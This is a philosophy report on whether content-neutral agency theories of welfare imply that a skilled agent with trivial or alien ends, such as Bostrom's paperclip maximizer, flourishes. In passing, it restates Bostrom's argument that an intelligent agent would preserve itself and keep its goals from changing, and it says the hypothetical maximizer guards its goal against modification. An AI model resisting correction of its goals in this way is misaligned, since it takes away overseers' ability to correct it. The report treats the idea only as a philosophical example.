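# Content-Neutral Views of Agency and Welfare: Would a Skilled Agent with Pointless or Alien Ends Flourish?

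## Welfare, agency and what "content-neutral" means

A theory of welfare is an account of what makes a life go well for the one who lives it. Philosophers have proposed pleasure, getting what one wants, friendship and knowledge, among other things. Some instead, or also, propose agency, the capacity to set goals, make plans and act on them. On their theories, an agent's life goes better for her if she exercises that capacity well or succeeds in what she sets out to do. On a content-neutral agency view, she benefits in this way whatever her goals are.

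Content-neutral views are appealing because they can explain why chess enriches one person's life and gardening another's without ranking the two activities. But an agent might plan brilliantly, overcome every obstacle and succeed in counting every blade of grass in a park or building an enormous heap of paperclips. If agency benefits the agent whatever its goals, this agent seems to flourish. Many philosophers reject content-neutral views because they find this conclusion unbelievable. Others accept the conclusion, and others add conditions on which goals count.

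### Welfare and its neighbours

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, a person's well-being is how well her life is going for her. The word "for" matters because something can be good without being good for itself. The serenity of a Vermeer painting, for example, is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. This report uses "welfare" and "well-being" interchangeably, and "flourishing" to mean a high level of welfare. "Flourishing" sometimes suggests that each creature has a natural purpose to fulfil, but that is not implied here.

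Welfare is one of several scales on which people rank lives, and the rankings can differ. Haybron (2007), in *Well-Being and Virtue*, describes Angela, a distinguished British diplomat of 62 who is about to retire to a villa in Tuscany, close to friends and grandchildren. When a crisis breaks out abroad, her government asks her to take a post in which she might help to prevent a war. She could refuse without regret, but she accepts and serves well for six more years. She then has only five years of retirement before she dies of a stroke, which would have killed her at the same moment had she retired earlier. Her choice is morally better than retiring, more admirable, and better for the world, but Haybron thinks she would plainly have been better off in Tuscany.

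A defender of agency theories can dispute that last judgement, because Angela exercises her abilities more fully in the job than she would have in the villa, and Haybron aims the example at theories that tie welfare to excellence. The dispute makes sense only because how admirably she lived and how well she fared are separate questions, and settling one does not settle the other.

Meaning in life is another scale, distinct from welfare. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, observes that if the two were the same property, nothing could make a richly meaningful life go better for the person living it. But if she were in pain, for instance, relieving it would make her life go better. He allows that meaning may contribute to welfare, but that would not make them the same property.

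Some philosophers doubt that "good for" is a distinct evaluative notion. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that calling pleasure good for me can mean only that my pleasure is good, or that my having it is good. Hurka (2020), in *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, similarly argues that any useful concept of well-being is either purely descriptive or reducible to what is simply good. For Hurka, then, asking whether a skilled agent with a pointless goal flourishes is at most asking whether its activity is simply good. Other philosophers often treat his account of human excellence as a theory of welfare, but he does not. The usual reply to Moore is that his argument assumes the point in dispute, that plain "good" is the only evaluative notion anyone needs.

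### Theories of welfare and the place of agency

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, so agency matters to welfare only for the experiences it brings. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker imagines an amateur sleuth who spends her last five years on the case of a missing child and dies wrongly believing that she has solved it. For a hedonist, her failure does not in itself reduce her welfare.

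Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its owner gets what she wants, whether or not she did anything to bring it about. This leads to a familiar difficulty. If a traveller wishes a sick stranger well and the stranger later recovers, the theory seems to imply that the traveller's life has gone better, even if she never hears of the recovery. One remedy is to count only the goals a person actually pursues. Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, calls the resulting theory "aim achievementism", the view that welfare consists in achieving one's aims, and traces it to T. M. Scanlon. Raibley's values-based theory is similar. It holds that a person benefits when she knowingly realizes, through her own activity, something she cares about and identifies with.

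Objective list theorists hold that several things are good for people, whether or not people want them. Hooker's list consists of pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. Agency appears on it at least as achievement, which is reaching a goal competently and, on most accounts, with difficulty.

Perfectionists hold that welfare consists in developing and exercising the capacities central to the kind of being one is. Aristotle, from whom the view descends, took the characteristic activity of human beings to be the exercise of reason. Planning and acting are uses of reason, so agency can be central to a perfectionist theory.

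In these theories, the benefit of agency can mean either exercise, which is using a capacity well, or success, which is reaching the goal one used it for. A mountaineer who climbs superbly but turns back a hundred metres short of the summit has exercise without success. Perfectionists tend to stress exercise and aim theorists tend to stress success, though many philosophers value both.

A further distinction separates a benefit in one respect from a life that goes well overall. It is clearest in the simplest desire theory, which Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, states exactly. Take only what a person wants for its own sake. Each want that she gets adds to her welfare an amount equal to its intensity, and each frustrated want subtracts an amount equal to its intensity. The welfare in her life is the total:

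welfare = (sum of the intensities of satisfied desires) − (sum of the intensities of frustrated desires)

Now suppose that she is thirsty and the only water is in a polluted river. Her thirst has an intensity of 5, and the illness she would get from drinking would frustrate desires with a combined intensity of 20. If she drinks, she gains 5 and loses 20, for a total of −15. If she stays thirsty, the total is −5. Quenching her thirst is good for her in one respect, because a life that includes it is better than an otherwise identical life that doesn't. Drinking is still a mistake overall, because the two lives open to her also differ in whether she gets ill.

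A single benefit is also different from how well a whole life goes. A lonely prisoner in constant pain who finishes a difficult crossword may be slightly better off than an otherwise identical prisoner who never finishes one, but nobody would say that either is flourishing. So even if skilled agency in a pointless cause is good for the agent in one respect, the agent's life may not go well overall.

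### Three claims inside "content-neutral"

Heathwood's formula contains a term for how much a person wants a thing and none for how much the thing is worth. Neutrality about content is an absence of that sort. Applied to agency, it permits many other factors to matter, such as how hard the goal was, how much skill it took or how deeply the agent cared. Only the value of the goal itself has no role. In practice, though, the label runs together three claims that a philosopher can accept or reject separately:

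- Openness: every end can count. There is no goal, however pointless, whose skilful pursuit or achievement could not add to the agent's welfare.
- Equal weight: the worth of an end makes no difference to how much it counts. If two agents match in skill, difficulty, commitment and success, they benefit equally, whatever their goals are worth.
- Completeness: agency is the whole of welfare. Nothing else, pleasure and friendship included, is good for an agent in itself.

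A philosopher can accept openness and reject equal weight by holding that achieving any end can add to welfare but that worthwhile ends add more. Suppose that any difficult achievement adds 10 units to a person's welfare, and that a worthwhile goal adds 5 more. Counting the grass then adds 10 units, and curing a disease adds 15.

Equal weight without openness sounds odder, but the values-based theory is an example. On that theory the size of a benefit depends on how important the goal is to the person and not on its objective worth. Yet some goals fall outside it altogether. To value something, in Raibley's sense, a person must understand what it is, care about it stably, and see the caring as part of who she is. A compulsion to wash one's hands fails that test. It fails because of the person's relation to it, and a perfectly worthless goal could pass. (He later amends the theory, partly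 because it gives no credit at all for small satisfactions such as wanting an apple and eating it.)

Someone who accepts both openness and equal weight may well deny completeness. Heathwood distinguishes the theory that welfare consists in achieving one's aims from the more modest thesis that achieving them is one good among several. The first has trouble with suffering, which is surely bad for the sufferer but often frustrates no aim. In *First steps in an axiology of goals*, Dorsey (2011) uses the novelist and politician John Buchan as a model of a life made good mainly by successful projects, but grants that Buchan would have been better off with fewer illnesses and that a delicious meal improves a life a little.

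Completeness can also hold without the other two. On the Aristotelian view, as Haybron describes it, welfare consists wholly or mainly in excellent activity. That excellence includes moral virtue, so cleverness in a bad or foolish cause does not count as excellent.

A theorist who accepts all three claims must conclude that the skilled agent with a pointless goal lacks nothing that welfare requires. A theorist who accepts only openness has to concede only that the agent's life contains some benefit, perhaps a small one.

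### Trivial, alien and evil ends

In this debate, an end is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A trivial end is one whose attainment has no value in itself. The standard example is John Rawls's person who wants only to count blades of grass. Hooker adds people who want a saucer of mud or to turn on as many radios as possible. Pursuing a trivial end need not be dull, and a trivial end is different from a futile means to something worthwhile. A morally neutral end is not necessarily trivial either. As Heathwood notes, playing the piano and climbing rocks are morally neutral, but few people would call them pointless.

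An alien end is one that human beings do not share or cannot see the point of. "Trivial" describes an end's value, while "alien" describes its relation to human concerns, and an end can be either without being the other. Counting blades of grass is trivial but easy to understand. If there were creatures that sensed magnetic fields and spent their lives arranging them into patterns, their art might be as good as music or as pointless as counting grass, and a human observer would have trouble telling which.

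Evil ends raise a different problem. In *Faring Well and Getting What You Want*, Heathwood (2014) concludes that the murderer Ted Bundy, who for years got exactly what he most wanted, was well off until his capture, and that this is part of what makes the case so sickening. Many people recoil from that conclusion, but it is hard to know how much they are judging Bundy's welfare and how much they are reacting with horror to what he did. Trivial and alien ends allow a cleaner test because they need not have victims.

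The most discussed agent with such an end is an artificial intelligence known as the paperclip maximizer. Its sole fundamental goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can affect. Bostrom (2012) describes it in *The Superintelligent Will*, alongside artificial intelligences whose sole fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the decimals of pi for ever. The maximizer makes paperclips for their own sake, not as a means to anything else or because it mistakes them for something better. Its existence need not be monotonous. Bostrom argues that, for almost any final goal, a sufficiently intelligent agent would have reason to preserve itself and to keep its goals from changing, so the maximizer would have plenty to plan for besides the clips. When using it to test theories of welfare, it is best to imagine a maximizer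 that hurts nobody, because dread of the terrible harm a powerful one might do could colour the verdict on its life, just as horror does in Bundy's case.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, so a very clever agent could have a foolish one. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A search for the best plan needs a goal, but it can work equally well with any goal. An agent that becomes better at planning finds better ways to get paperclips, but this does not by itself give it a reason to stop wanting them. Bostrom allows for some weak constraints, since a very simple mind might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose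 Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that extremely intelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as theoretical constructions and as physically possible machines. A test case requires only this narrower version.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about intelligence, and he deliberately does not extend it to rationality in every sense of the word. Perhaps a fully rational agent would recognize that paperclips are not worth devoting a life to. The paperclip maximizer would then be highly intelligent but not fully rational. So a philosopher who thinks that exercising agency well includes choosing good ends can accept the orthogonality thesis and still deny that the maximizer exercises agency well.

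### The form of the objection

The case against content-neutral views is a reductio ad absurdum, Latin for "reduction to absurdity". One assumes a claim for the sake of argument, derives a consequence from it, and rejects the claim because the consequence is unacceptable. Heathwood lays out the parallel argument against desire theories in numbered premises, and the version for agency looks like this:

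1. If a content-neutral agency view is true, then a capable optimizer, an agent that pursues one trivial or alien end with great skill, flourishes.
2. A capable optimizer does not flourish.
3. Therefore no content-neutral agency view is true.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. But the supposedly absurd consequence is a judgement about a life, not a contradiction, so the argument's strength depends on how confident one is that the optimizer does not flourish, compared with one's confidence in the theory. Defenders of the theory may accept the consequence or deny that it follows. The first premise also tacitly assumes that the optimizer can fare well or badly, and that one theory of welfare covers every being that can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the second assumption as the most common view, but some philosophers think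 that humans and non-humans need different theories.

"Flourishes" must also mean the same thing in both premises. If the second premise seems true only because the optimizer's life is not admirable, or does the world no good, then the premise is not yet about welfare. And if a view implies only that the optimizer benefits in one respect, it is no objection to that view that the optimizer's life does not go well overall.

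## The objection from pointless lives

Philosophers who press this objection usually begin with a few strange characters: a person who wants a saucer of mud, a man who counts blades of grass, Sisyphus with a passion for rolling stones, and a man who turns on every radio within reach. John Rawls was the only one of the philosophers who invented these characters who was asking what is good for a person, and he concluded that counting grass was good for the man who did it.

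### Where the cases come from

The saucer of mud comes from *Intention*, a 1957 book by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe about what it is to act for a reason. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, explains her argument through a farmer who is asked why he wants to go to market. He says he wants to buy a Jersey cow, and when asked why, he says a farm like his could do with one. Asking what he wants with something he could do with would be absurd, so the questions stop there. Anscombe held that anyone who wants something for a reason must have such a stopping point, a description of the thing as pleasant, healthy or good in some other way. Someone who insists on having a saucer of mud but sees nothing good in having it has no stopping point, and Anscombe thought this person's talk of wanting made no sense.

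She was writing about the concept of wanting, not welfare. But if she was right, nobody could devote a life to saucers of mud, so such a life could not be a counterexample to a theory of welfare.

Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, replies that much of the bafflement comes from grammar. A person who says "I want a fish" in a restaurant wants to eat one, and a person who says it on a riverbank wants to catch one. Listeners fill in the rest because they know what people usually want, but nobody knows how to fill in "I want a saucer of mud". If the speaker explains that she wants someone to bring her a saucer of mud and put it in her hands, everybody understands her, which is why they conclude that she is weird. Not knowing what a person wants is different from not seeing why anyone would want it. That seems right, and it applies to the capable optimizer,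 whose goal of "as many paperclips as possible" is perfectly clear, however odd.

Taylor (1967), in *The Meaning of Life*, takes the myth of Sisyphus as a clear picture of a meaningless existence. The gods condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill for ever, only to see it roll back down each time. Taylor varies the story to find out what makes this life meaningless. It would be no more meaningful if the stone were only a pebble, so the hard labour is not the problem. Rolling a different stone each time would not help either. But if the stones stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful and lasting temple, his work would have a point.

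Taylor then imagines that the gods take pity on Sisyphus and implant in him an overwhelming desire to roll stones. Nothing else changes, and Taylor insists that the activity is as pointless as before. But Sisyphus's life now has a meaning for him, and Taylor comes to prefer it to the life of the temple builder, who after finishing could only contemplate his temple for eternity. The case is about meaning, so it doesn't directly settle anything about welfare. Still, Taylor calls the gods' afterthought merciful, and mercy normally leaves people better off.

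### Rawls's grass counter

Rawls (1999) argues in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, that a person's good depends on her rational plan of life. This is the plan she would choose, from those that satisfy the principles of rational choice, if she knew all the relevant facts and carefully considered the consequences. Rawls calls this definition purely formal because it does not by itself favour any ends over others.

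Rawls uses facts about human beings to explain why rational plans nevertheless tend to include familiar goods such as friendship, knowledge and meaningful work. One of these facts is what he calls the Aristotelian Principle. Other things equal, people enjoy exercising their developed abilities, and they enjoy it more the more developed the ability or the more complex its exercise. Someone who can play both chess and checkers, for example, generally prefers chess. Rawls pictures activities as forming chains, in which each activity uses all the skills of the one below it and more. People tend to move up these chains until the strain of learning cancels out the extra enjoyment, or until going further would take time and energy from something they prefer. So most people tie their shoelaces in the ordinary way, but a prisoner with little else to do might invent elaborate ways of tying them.

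Rawls offers the Aristotelian Principle as a claim about motivation, a fact about what people enjoy that natural selection may explain, though its name can make it sound like a standard of human excellence. It doesn't imply that chess is worth more than checkers, or that a person content with checkers is making a mistake. It also doesn't favour any particular aim, since people can progress to more complex activities from almost any starting point.

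Rawls presents the grass counter as an exception to this principle. The man's only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He is intelligent, and he makes his living by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls grants that such a man would surprise us and that we would look for other explanations, such as that he is neurotic and counts grass to avoid other people. But if it really is his nature to enjoy counting and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, then a rational plan for him will centre on counting, and Rawls accepts that this makes counting good for him. Rawls mentions the case only to show that his definition of a person's good would still hold if the Aristotelian Principle were false.

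Rawls's verdict is easier to accept in its original context than in later summaries. The man enjoys counting, so a hedonist could agree that it is good for him. He also cannot come to enjoy anything else, so he has no better plan. Rawls is therefore not claiming that counting would be as good for him as friendship and science are for others.

### From radios to welfare

The man who turns on radios comes from a 1993 essay by the American philosopher Warren Quinn. *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* (Boswell 2018) describes him as being in a peculiar state that causes him to turn on any radio at hand, though he doesn't want to hear anything or bring anything else about. Quinn was arguing against subjectivism, the view that moral thought ultimately rests on attitudes such as desires and preferences, not on beliefs that could be true. He argued that a bare disposition to turn on radios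 cannot make turning them on reasonable, because the man has no idea what would be good about it. Anscombe had asked whether anyone could make sense of the claim that a person wants mud. On Boswell's reading, Quinn was more concerned with whether a person can make sense of his own action.

Lenman thinks the example refutes only a crude subjectivism. A single desire may not give a person reasons if it is cut off from everything else she cares about, but human desires come in large and stable patterns. Someone might turn on a radio because she likes music, doesn't want a joyless life, and wants other people to like her. She is acting on desires too, and her behavior isn't puzzling.

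Hooker uses the examples of the mud, the grass and the radios to argue against the theory that getting what one wants makes one's life go well. He grants that any pleasure these people take in getting what they want is good for them, but thinks that the mere fulfilment of such desires is not. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, calls this the problem of "worthless" desires and distinguishes it from the problem of the traveller who wishes a sick stranger well. The stranger's recovery is well worth wanting but seems to have nothing to do with the traveller's welfare, whereas a person's desire to have exactly 92 friends concerns her own life but still seems worthless. Counting only the goals a person actually pursues excludes the traveller's wish but not the grass counter's, because he does pursue his goal.

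### The argument in steps

The earlier three-line reductio went from the theory straight to the optimizer's flourishing. Splitting that move into steps makes it easier to see what a defender could deny:

1. An agent flourishes to the extent that it exercises its agency skilfully, or succeeds in its ends, whatever those ends are.
2. A capable optimizer exercises its agency very skilfully and succeeds in its end.
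3. So a capable optimizer flourishes.
4. But a capable optimizer does not flourish.
5. So the theory in step 1 is false.

A defender of the theory could deny step 2 by arguing that the optimizer's agency is defective. Perhaps exercising agency well includes choosing ends well, or perhaps a machine that sees nothing good in paperclips doesn't, in Anscombe's sense, want them. These defences may mean that the theory is no longer content-neutral. According to *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009), Anscombe allowed that a person could be mistaken in thinking that a thing has some good feature, but she required the feature to be a real form of good. If a theory of welfare adopted her requirement, an agent would have to aim at something that at least appeared to have real value.

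Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 only because step 1 makes skilled agency sufficient for flourishing. Someone who regards agency as one good among several will reject step 1 as too strong. A philosopher who instead denies step 4 needs to explain why it seems so obvious. Perhaps people are reacting to how silly the optimizer's life is.

The theory claims that the worth of an end does not matter and that agency is the whole of welfare. If steps 2 and 4 are both true, at least one of these claims is false, but the argument does not show which. Perhaps the optimizer fails to flourish because it has no friends and feels no pleasure, in which case its pointless end may be irrelevant.

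An objector who wants to test neutrality by itself needs a comparison. To decide whether something is an element of well-being, Hooker imagines two lives that are as alike as possible except that one contains more of it, and asks which is better for the person living it. If one is better, he checks whether some other difference between the lives explains why. Taylor's story suggests such a pair. In one version Sisyphus's stones roll back down, and in the other the same labour produces a temple.

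The optimizer could have a twin that makes vaccines, with equal skill, difficulty and success. If the vaccine maker's life goes better for it, and not because it has more pleasure, gratitude or friendship, then the worth of an agent's ends affects its welfare and the equal-weight claim is false. To refute openness, the claim that every end can count, we would have to compare the optimizer with a copy that bungles the same project. If the optimizer is no better off than the bungler, then skill and success in that project add nothing to its welfare, and openness is false.

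These comparisons are harder to judge than the original case. Many people who are sure that a paperclip maker does not flourish may be unsure whether it is better off than a clumsier one.

### Simple activities and pointless goals

The old cases have another weakness as a test of neutrality. Their characters repeat a simple task for a pointless goal. Either the simple repetition or the pointlessness might make a life seem poor, and the cases do not show how much each contributes.

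| Life | Activity | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Grass counter at his counting | Simple and repetitive | Pointless |
| Sisyphus with the implanted desire | Simple and repetitive | Pointless |
| Man who turns on radios | Simple and repetitive | None beyond the act itself |
| Sisyphus building the temple | Simple and repetitive | Worthwhile |
| Scientist searching for a cure | Varied, long and difficult | Worthwhile |
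| Capable optimizer | Varied, long and difficult | Pointless |

The temple builder shows that repetitive work can have a point. Conversely, a capable optimizer with a pointless goal can have varied work. A paperclip maximizer that starts with one small workshop, for example, has to learn metallurgy, find ore, raise money, design factories, bargain with suppliers, and change its plans when a mine floods. It may pursue its goal for centuries without doing the same thing two days in a row.

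Rawls, in his discussion of chains of activities, thinks that human ingenuity can usually find a more demanding version of any activity, so a pointless one need not stay simple. The grass counter might work out how to estimate the grass in a meadow from a few samples, build instruments to check his estimates, and learn how different grasses grow. If he now seems better off than when he was counting blades one at a time, part of the original reaction was to the simplicity of the counting. If he still seems to be missing something, the pointlessness of the goal may explain the rest of the reaction.

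The paperclip maximizer also differs from Sisyphus in that its work is not undone. Taylor says that an activity has meaning if it has some significant culmination, a more or less lasting end towards which it was directed. The paperclips could last for a very long time, so if they lack anything Taylor requires, it is significance.

However, it is difficult to make an activity complex without also giving it some value. An optimizer that masters metallurgy learns much physics and chemistry, and Hooker regards knowledge of the basic truths of physics as more important than knowledge of trivial facts such as old batting averages. If such knowledge is good for the one who has it, the optimizer benefits from learning it even if the paperclips are worthless. An objector therefore has to set aside any benefit from knowledge, as Hooker sets aside pleasure in the case of the grass counter. Otherwise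 a defender could cite that benefit as evidence that pointless agency is good for the agent.

### Why replies to the old cases may fail

One reply to the grass counter case is that counting hardly exercises his abilities. On a theory that measures welfare by the exercise of complex skills, he gains little from counting, and his mathematics may well do him more good, though he does it only for money. The theory explains why his devotion to grass looks like a waste without considering what grass-counting is worth. But the same theory implies that the optimizer has a high level of welfare.

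Rawls's suggestion that the man is neurotic offers another reply to the objection. If he counts grass because he is afraid of people, his loneliness may be why his life seems bad. But the optimizer may simply want paperclips, without using its project to avoid something it fears and without any unmet need for company.

Barrett lists other standard replies to the problem of worthless desires. One is to count only the desires that a person would have if she were informed and rational. This could exclude the desire to count grass if the man, unlike Rawls's, would prefer mathematics or friendship after giving them a proper try. People often come to enjoy new things by trying them, but nothing guarantees that the optimizer would. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it might learn everything about music and still want paperclips.

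Another reply is to count only the desires that a person can justify with reasons. The optimizer could explain at length why it needs a new furnace, but every explanation would end with its aim of making paperclips. Lenman's appeal to patterns of desire doesn't clearly help the optimizer either. His radio listener cares about several things, such as pleasure and other people's good opinion, and these concerns are partly independent of one another. The optimizer has thousands of desires, but they all depend on its desire for paperclips. It is unclear whether this structure is rich enough to give it reasons. Lenman is also writing about reasons for action, so connecting his point to welfare would require a further argument.

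The remaining reply on Barrett's list is to distrust intuitions about what is good for people with very unusual desires. This reply applies at least as well to the optimizer as to the grass counter. A person can imagine spending a summer counting grass and predict being miserable, but that prediction is a poor guide to what is good even for Rawls's man, and a worse guide for a mind with no human needs.

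The optimizer is also harder to pity than the grass counter. A reader who thinks the grass counter's life goes badly may be comparing it with the life a clever human being usually has, with friends, interests and perhaps a career in mathematics. Rawls stipulates that this man cannot enjoy such a life, but the comparison is hard to ignore. The optimizer never had the prospect of another kind of life, so it may have missed nothing. In this respect the optimizer is a weaker counterexample to content-neutral views, even though its skill defeats the reply that its activity is too simple.

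### The opposite mistake

A theory can also be too strict about which ends count. Suppose the magnetic artists imagined earlier, who spend their lives arranging fields that humans cannot sense, are producing something as good as music. A theory that dismissed their lives as pointless would make the opposite mistake to one that counted worthless goals as good for the agent. Any condition on which ends count has to avoid both mistakes, so excluding the paperclip maximizer is not enough.

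Lenman's point about the fish shows how easily the stricter mistake could happen. People understand one another's wants quickly because they share a great deal of background, and they share much less with an alien. Someone who could not sense the field might find "I want the field to turn twice at the edge" as mad as a request for mud, though it might make excellent sense to the artists.

Asking the artists to explain the point of their work might not settle whether it is worthwhile. Gosling imagines being asked, on holiday in a small town, why he wants breakfast. He has no ready answer because he has always had breakfast and has never thought about what is good about it, though there may well be plenty of good in it. A magnetic artist might be just as stuck, or might give an answer that humans could not follow. Neither response would show that the art is worthless.

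## First content-neutral position: achieving a goal is good for you whatever the goal

A theory that puts no condition on ends cannot wrongly exclude those of the magnetic artists. In his 2004 paper *Welfare and the Achievement of Goals*, the philosopher Simon Keller defended such a theory, which he called the Unrestricted View. It holds that a person's life goes better in one respect when she achieves a goal, even if the goal is crazy, self-destructive, irrational or immoral. One of his examples is the goal of eating gravel.

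*Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* (Portmore 2007) distinguishes the benefit of succeeding from the benefits that come with success. Suppose a woman founds a company to get rich, and succeeds. The money is good for her, but it would have been just as good if she had inherited it from an uncle. Running the company may have developed her abilities, but it would have done so even if the company had gone bankrupt. On what Portmore calls the Achievement View, her success can benefit her in a further way, because her own efforts brought about what she intended. If the company had failed and her uncle had then left her millions, she would have become rich without achieving anything.

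On a purely instrumental view, this extra benefit does not exist, and achieving a goal is good for a person only because of what it brings her, such as money or satisfaction. T. M. Scanlon accepts the extra benefit, but only for rational goals. Other philosophers limit it to goals whose objects are valuable, or to goals that the person did not adopt for bad reasons. Keller accepts it without any of these limits.

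### The argument from success and failure

Keller's case begins with examples. He thinks that some ordinary judgements about welfare draw distinctions that only the Unrestricted View can support.

Suppose Anna and Ben each set out to eat a hundred pieces of gravel before midnight. Both eat all hundred, with the same effort and damage to their teeth. But Ben's watch is slow, so he finishes at five past midnight. He never finds out, so he is as pleased as Anna. It is natural to say things went slightly better for Anna, because she achieved her goal.

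If Anna is better off than Ben, the other theories have trouble explaining why. The instrumental view implies that they are equally well off, because the consequences are the same. So does a theory that counts only the exercise of abilities, since Ben exercised his as fully as Anna did. Von Kriegstein (2024) makes a related complaint about one form of perfectionism, that it is not sensitive enough to the difference between success and failure to account for the value of achievement. A theory limited to rational or valuable goals implies that Anna gains nothing from succeeding, because eating gravel before midnight is neither rational nor valuable, while the Unrestricted View implies that she gains something.

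The weak point is the judgement that Anna did better, which may mean only that she did better at eating gravel before midnight. A burglar who opens the safe does better than one who doesn't, and people can say so without thinking about how well either burglar's life is going. One test is whether a friend who cared about Ben for his own sake would be sorry that his watch was slow. The friend might be a little sorry, but it is hard to be confident that this regret would be about Ben's welfare.

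A defender can start instead from a case where the judgement is firmer. Portmore describes Dr. Smith, a scientist who neglects her family and gives up professional recognition to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease. She finds it, but has a heart attack on her way to publish, a stranger destroys her records, and she dies a few days later. Her goal was to cure people, and she has cured nobody. Portmore thinks this is a terrible misfortune for her, although she exercised her abilities as brilliantly as she would have if she had succeeded. Her efforts did not bring about what she meant them to, and the same is true of Ben's, so the defender can ask why that should matter in her case but not in his.

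Someone who limits the benefit to worthwhile goals can reply that a thing can have value in one combination and none in another, so success may be good for a person only when the goal is worth achieving. This position is coherent, and the argument from Dr. Smith does not refute it. But the argument does show that such a theorist must add a condition and explain it, whereas Keller needs only the relation between effort and result. Whether that simplicity is an advantage depends on what one thinks about Anna.

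### Why the gravel eater is still badly off

The Unrestricted View does not have the absurd implication that people should take up eating gravel, because Keller makes it one part of a wider theory of welfare in which other things, such as pleasure, also count. Suppose that meeting her goal is worth 2 units to Anna, and that her broken teeth and stomach pains lower her welfare by 30. Eating the gravel is then a mistake overall, like drinking from the polluted river, and the view adds only that Anna, at −28, is slightly better off than Ben, at −30.

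Keller's dissertation, *On Welfare*, also distinguishes well-being, which is how things are going for someone at a time, from success, which is how they go over an extended period. A person can have one without the other. A climber with frostbite may be doing badly on every day of an expedition that she and everyone else would call a success.

A wider theory also helps with self-destructive goals. The hardest case is a person whose one goal is to fare badly. If welfare consisted only in achieving goals, his success would make him fare well, so he would have failed. Raibley, who discusses the same puzzle for his own theory, thinks the solution is to treat success as one good among several. A man who ruins his health and drives away his friends can then fare very badly overall, even though getting what he wanted improves his life in one respect.

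However, the protection Keller gets from the wider theory depends on how large the benefit is. According to Portmore, Keller measures it by productive effort, meaning effort that helps to bring the goal about. He accepts that, in this respect, a person's life will go best if she adopts goals that she will achieve and that draw as much effort as possible out of her, whether or not they are worthwhile. So if 2 units is the right figure for one evening of gravel, a lifetime of it might add up to a large benefit. Keller can give pain more weight or cap what achievement contributes, but the claim that success is good in one respect doesn't commit him to either. Dorsey counts the comparison between long-term projects and minor, short-term goods among the main problems for any theory that makes projects the primary element of welfare.

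### Goals a person identifies with

Raibley's values-based theory, like Keller's, ignores the objective worth of ends, but it starts from valuing rather than aiming. In *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, Raibley (2010) points out that aims are only one of the things people value. Someone who loves fishing takes part in it, and someone who loves her brother looks after the relationship, but neither need be trying to complete anything. His theory therefore counts more things toward welfare than Keller's does.

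In another way Raibley's theory counts less than the Unrestricted View, because a goal matters only if the person identifies with her wish for it. Someone who identifies with a wish sees it as part of who she is, and is typically wholehearted about it and treats it as justifying what she does. Raibley applies this to a case of Derek Parfit's, in which a drug gives someone an overwhelming desire every morning for another injection. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and they are always plentiful. If the addict plans each morning to get her injection and succeeds, the Unrestricted View seems to imply that she has an achievement every day. On Raibley's theory the injections do not benefit her directly unless she stably identifies with the desire, which seems unlikely.

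Raibley's theory distinguishes two cases of eating gravel that Keller treats alike. A woman gains nothing by succeeding if she eats gravel on an impulse she wishes she didn't have, but she gains something if she has always cared about eating gravel and thinks of herself as a gravel eater. She does not need to believe that eating gravel is objectively worthwhile. Raibley thinks that people can value finishing a marathon, for example, without taking any position on its objective worth.

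Raibley can also condemn harmful goals without judging their worth. He describes a model agent who realizes her values and is firmly disposed to keep doing so in the circumstances she is likely to meet. She has resources in reserve, a healthy body, a generally cheerful outlook and emotions that suit her situation. Other people fare well to the extent that they resemble her. Health and cheerfulness are therefore directly good for a person, as parts of what keeps her able to act on her values. For the same reason, a person who damages her brain with drugs harms herself even if she values doing it.

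This filter excludes eating gravel, since a person with a perforated stomach is less able to pursue anything, but it allows counting blades of grass. Counting doesn't harm the counter's health, and it may keep him in good spirits if he enjoys the work. The capable optimizer does even better by this measure, because it keeps spare factories and several plans in reserve and is very firmly disposed to succeed.

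### Does the optimizer have a goal?

A thermostat is disposed to keep a room at 20 degrees. If that were enough for having a goal, the Unrestricted View would imply that thermostats benefit whenever the heating works. Portmore excludes them with two conditions. To have a goal, as opposed to a mere desire, one must intend to bring something about through one's own efforts, and must therefore believe that one can do something about it. He may want an immortal soul, but he cannot make having one his goal, because he does not believe he can do anything to get one.

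The paperclip maximizer seems to meet these conditions, because it works out what its factories will produce, chooses between plans and abandons the ones that fail. A sceptic could answer that "intend" and "believe" are only shorthand for what the machine does. In *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2017), Heathwood similarly distinguishes being disposed to act to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. But attraction is not part of Portmore's definition, and Keller's view requires only goals, so an optimizer that really plans but feels nothing would still seem to qualify.

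Raibley requires more, and it is less clear whether the optimizer meets his conditions. It has no competing wishes, so it is never in conflict about paperclips. It also protects its goal from change, much as a person actively works to keep alive what Raibley calls her "ownmost" values. But it does so only because a future self with a different goal would make fewer paperclips, which is a different motive from wanting to remain a person who loves music. Raibley also holds that valuing is in significant part emotional, so an optimizer without emotions would not value anything in his sense, though one with emotions might. His model agent represents the best functioning of the human system for guiding action, so applying his theory to a machine would first require a corresponding model for machines.

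It is also unclear when the optimizer succeeds. If its goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, one avoidable loss in a flooded mine means it has failed, even if it has made trillions. The natural response is to count partial success, or smaller goals achieved along the way, such as opening the mine and building the furnace. Either response makes it important to know how much each success is worth.

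### Number, strength, effort and sacrifice

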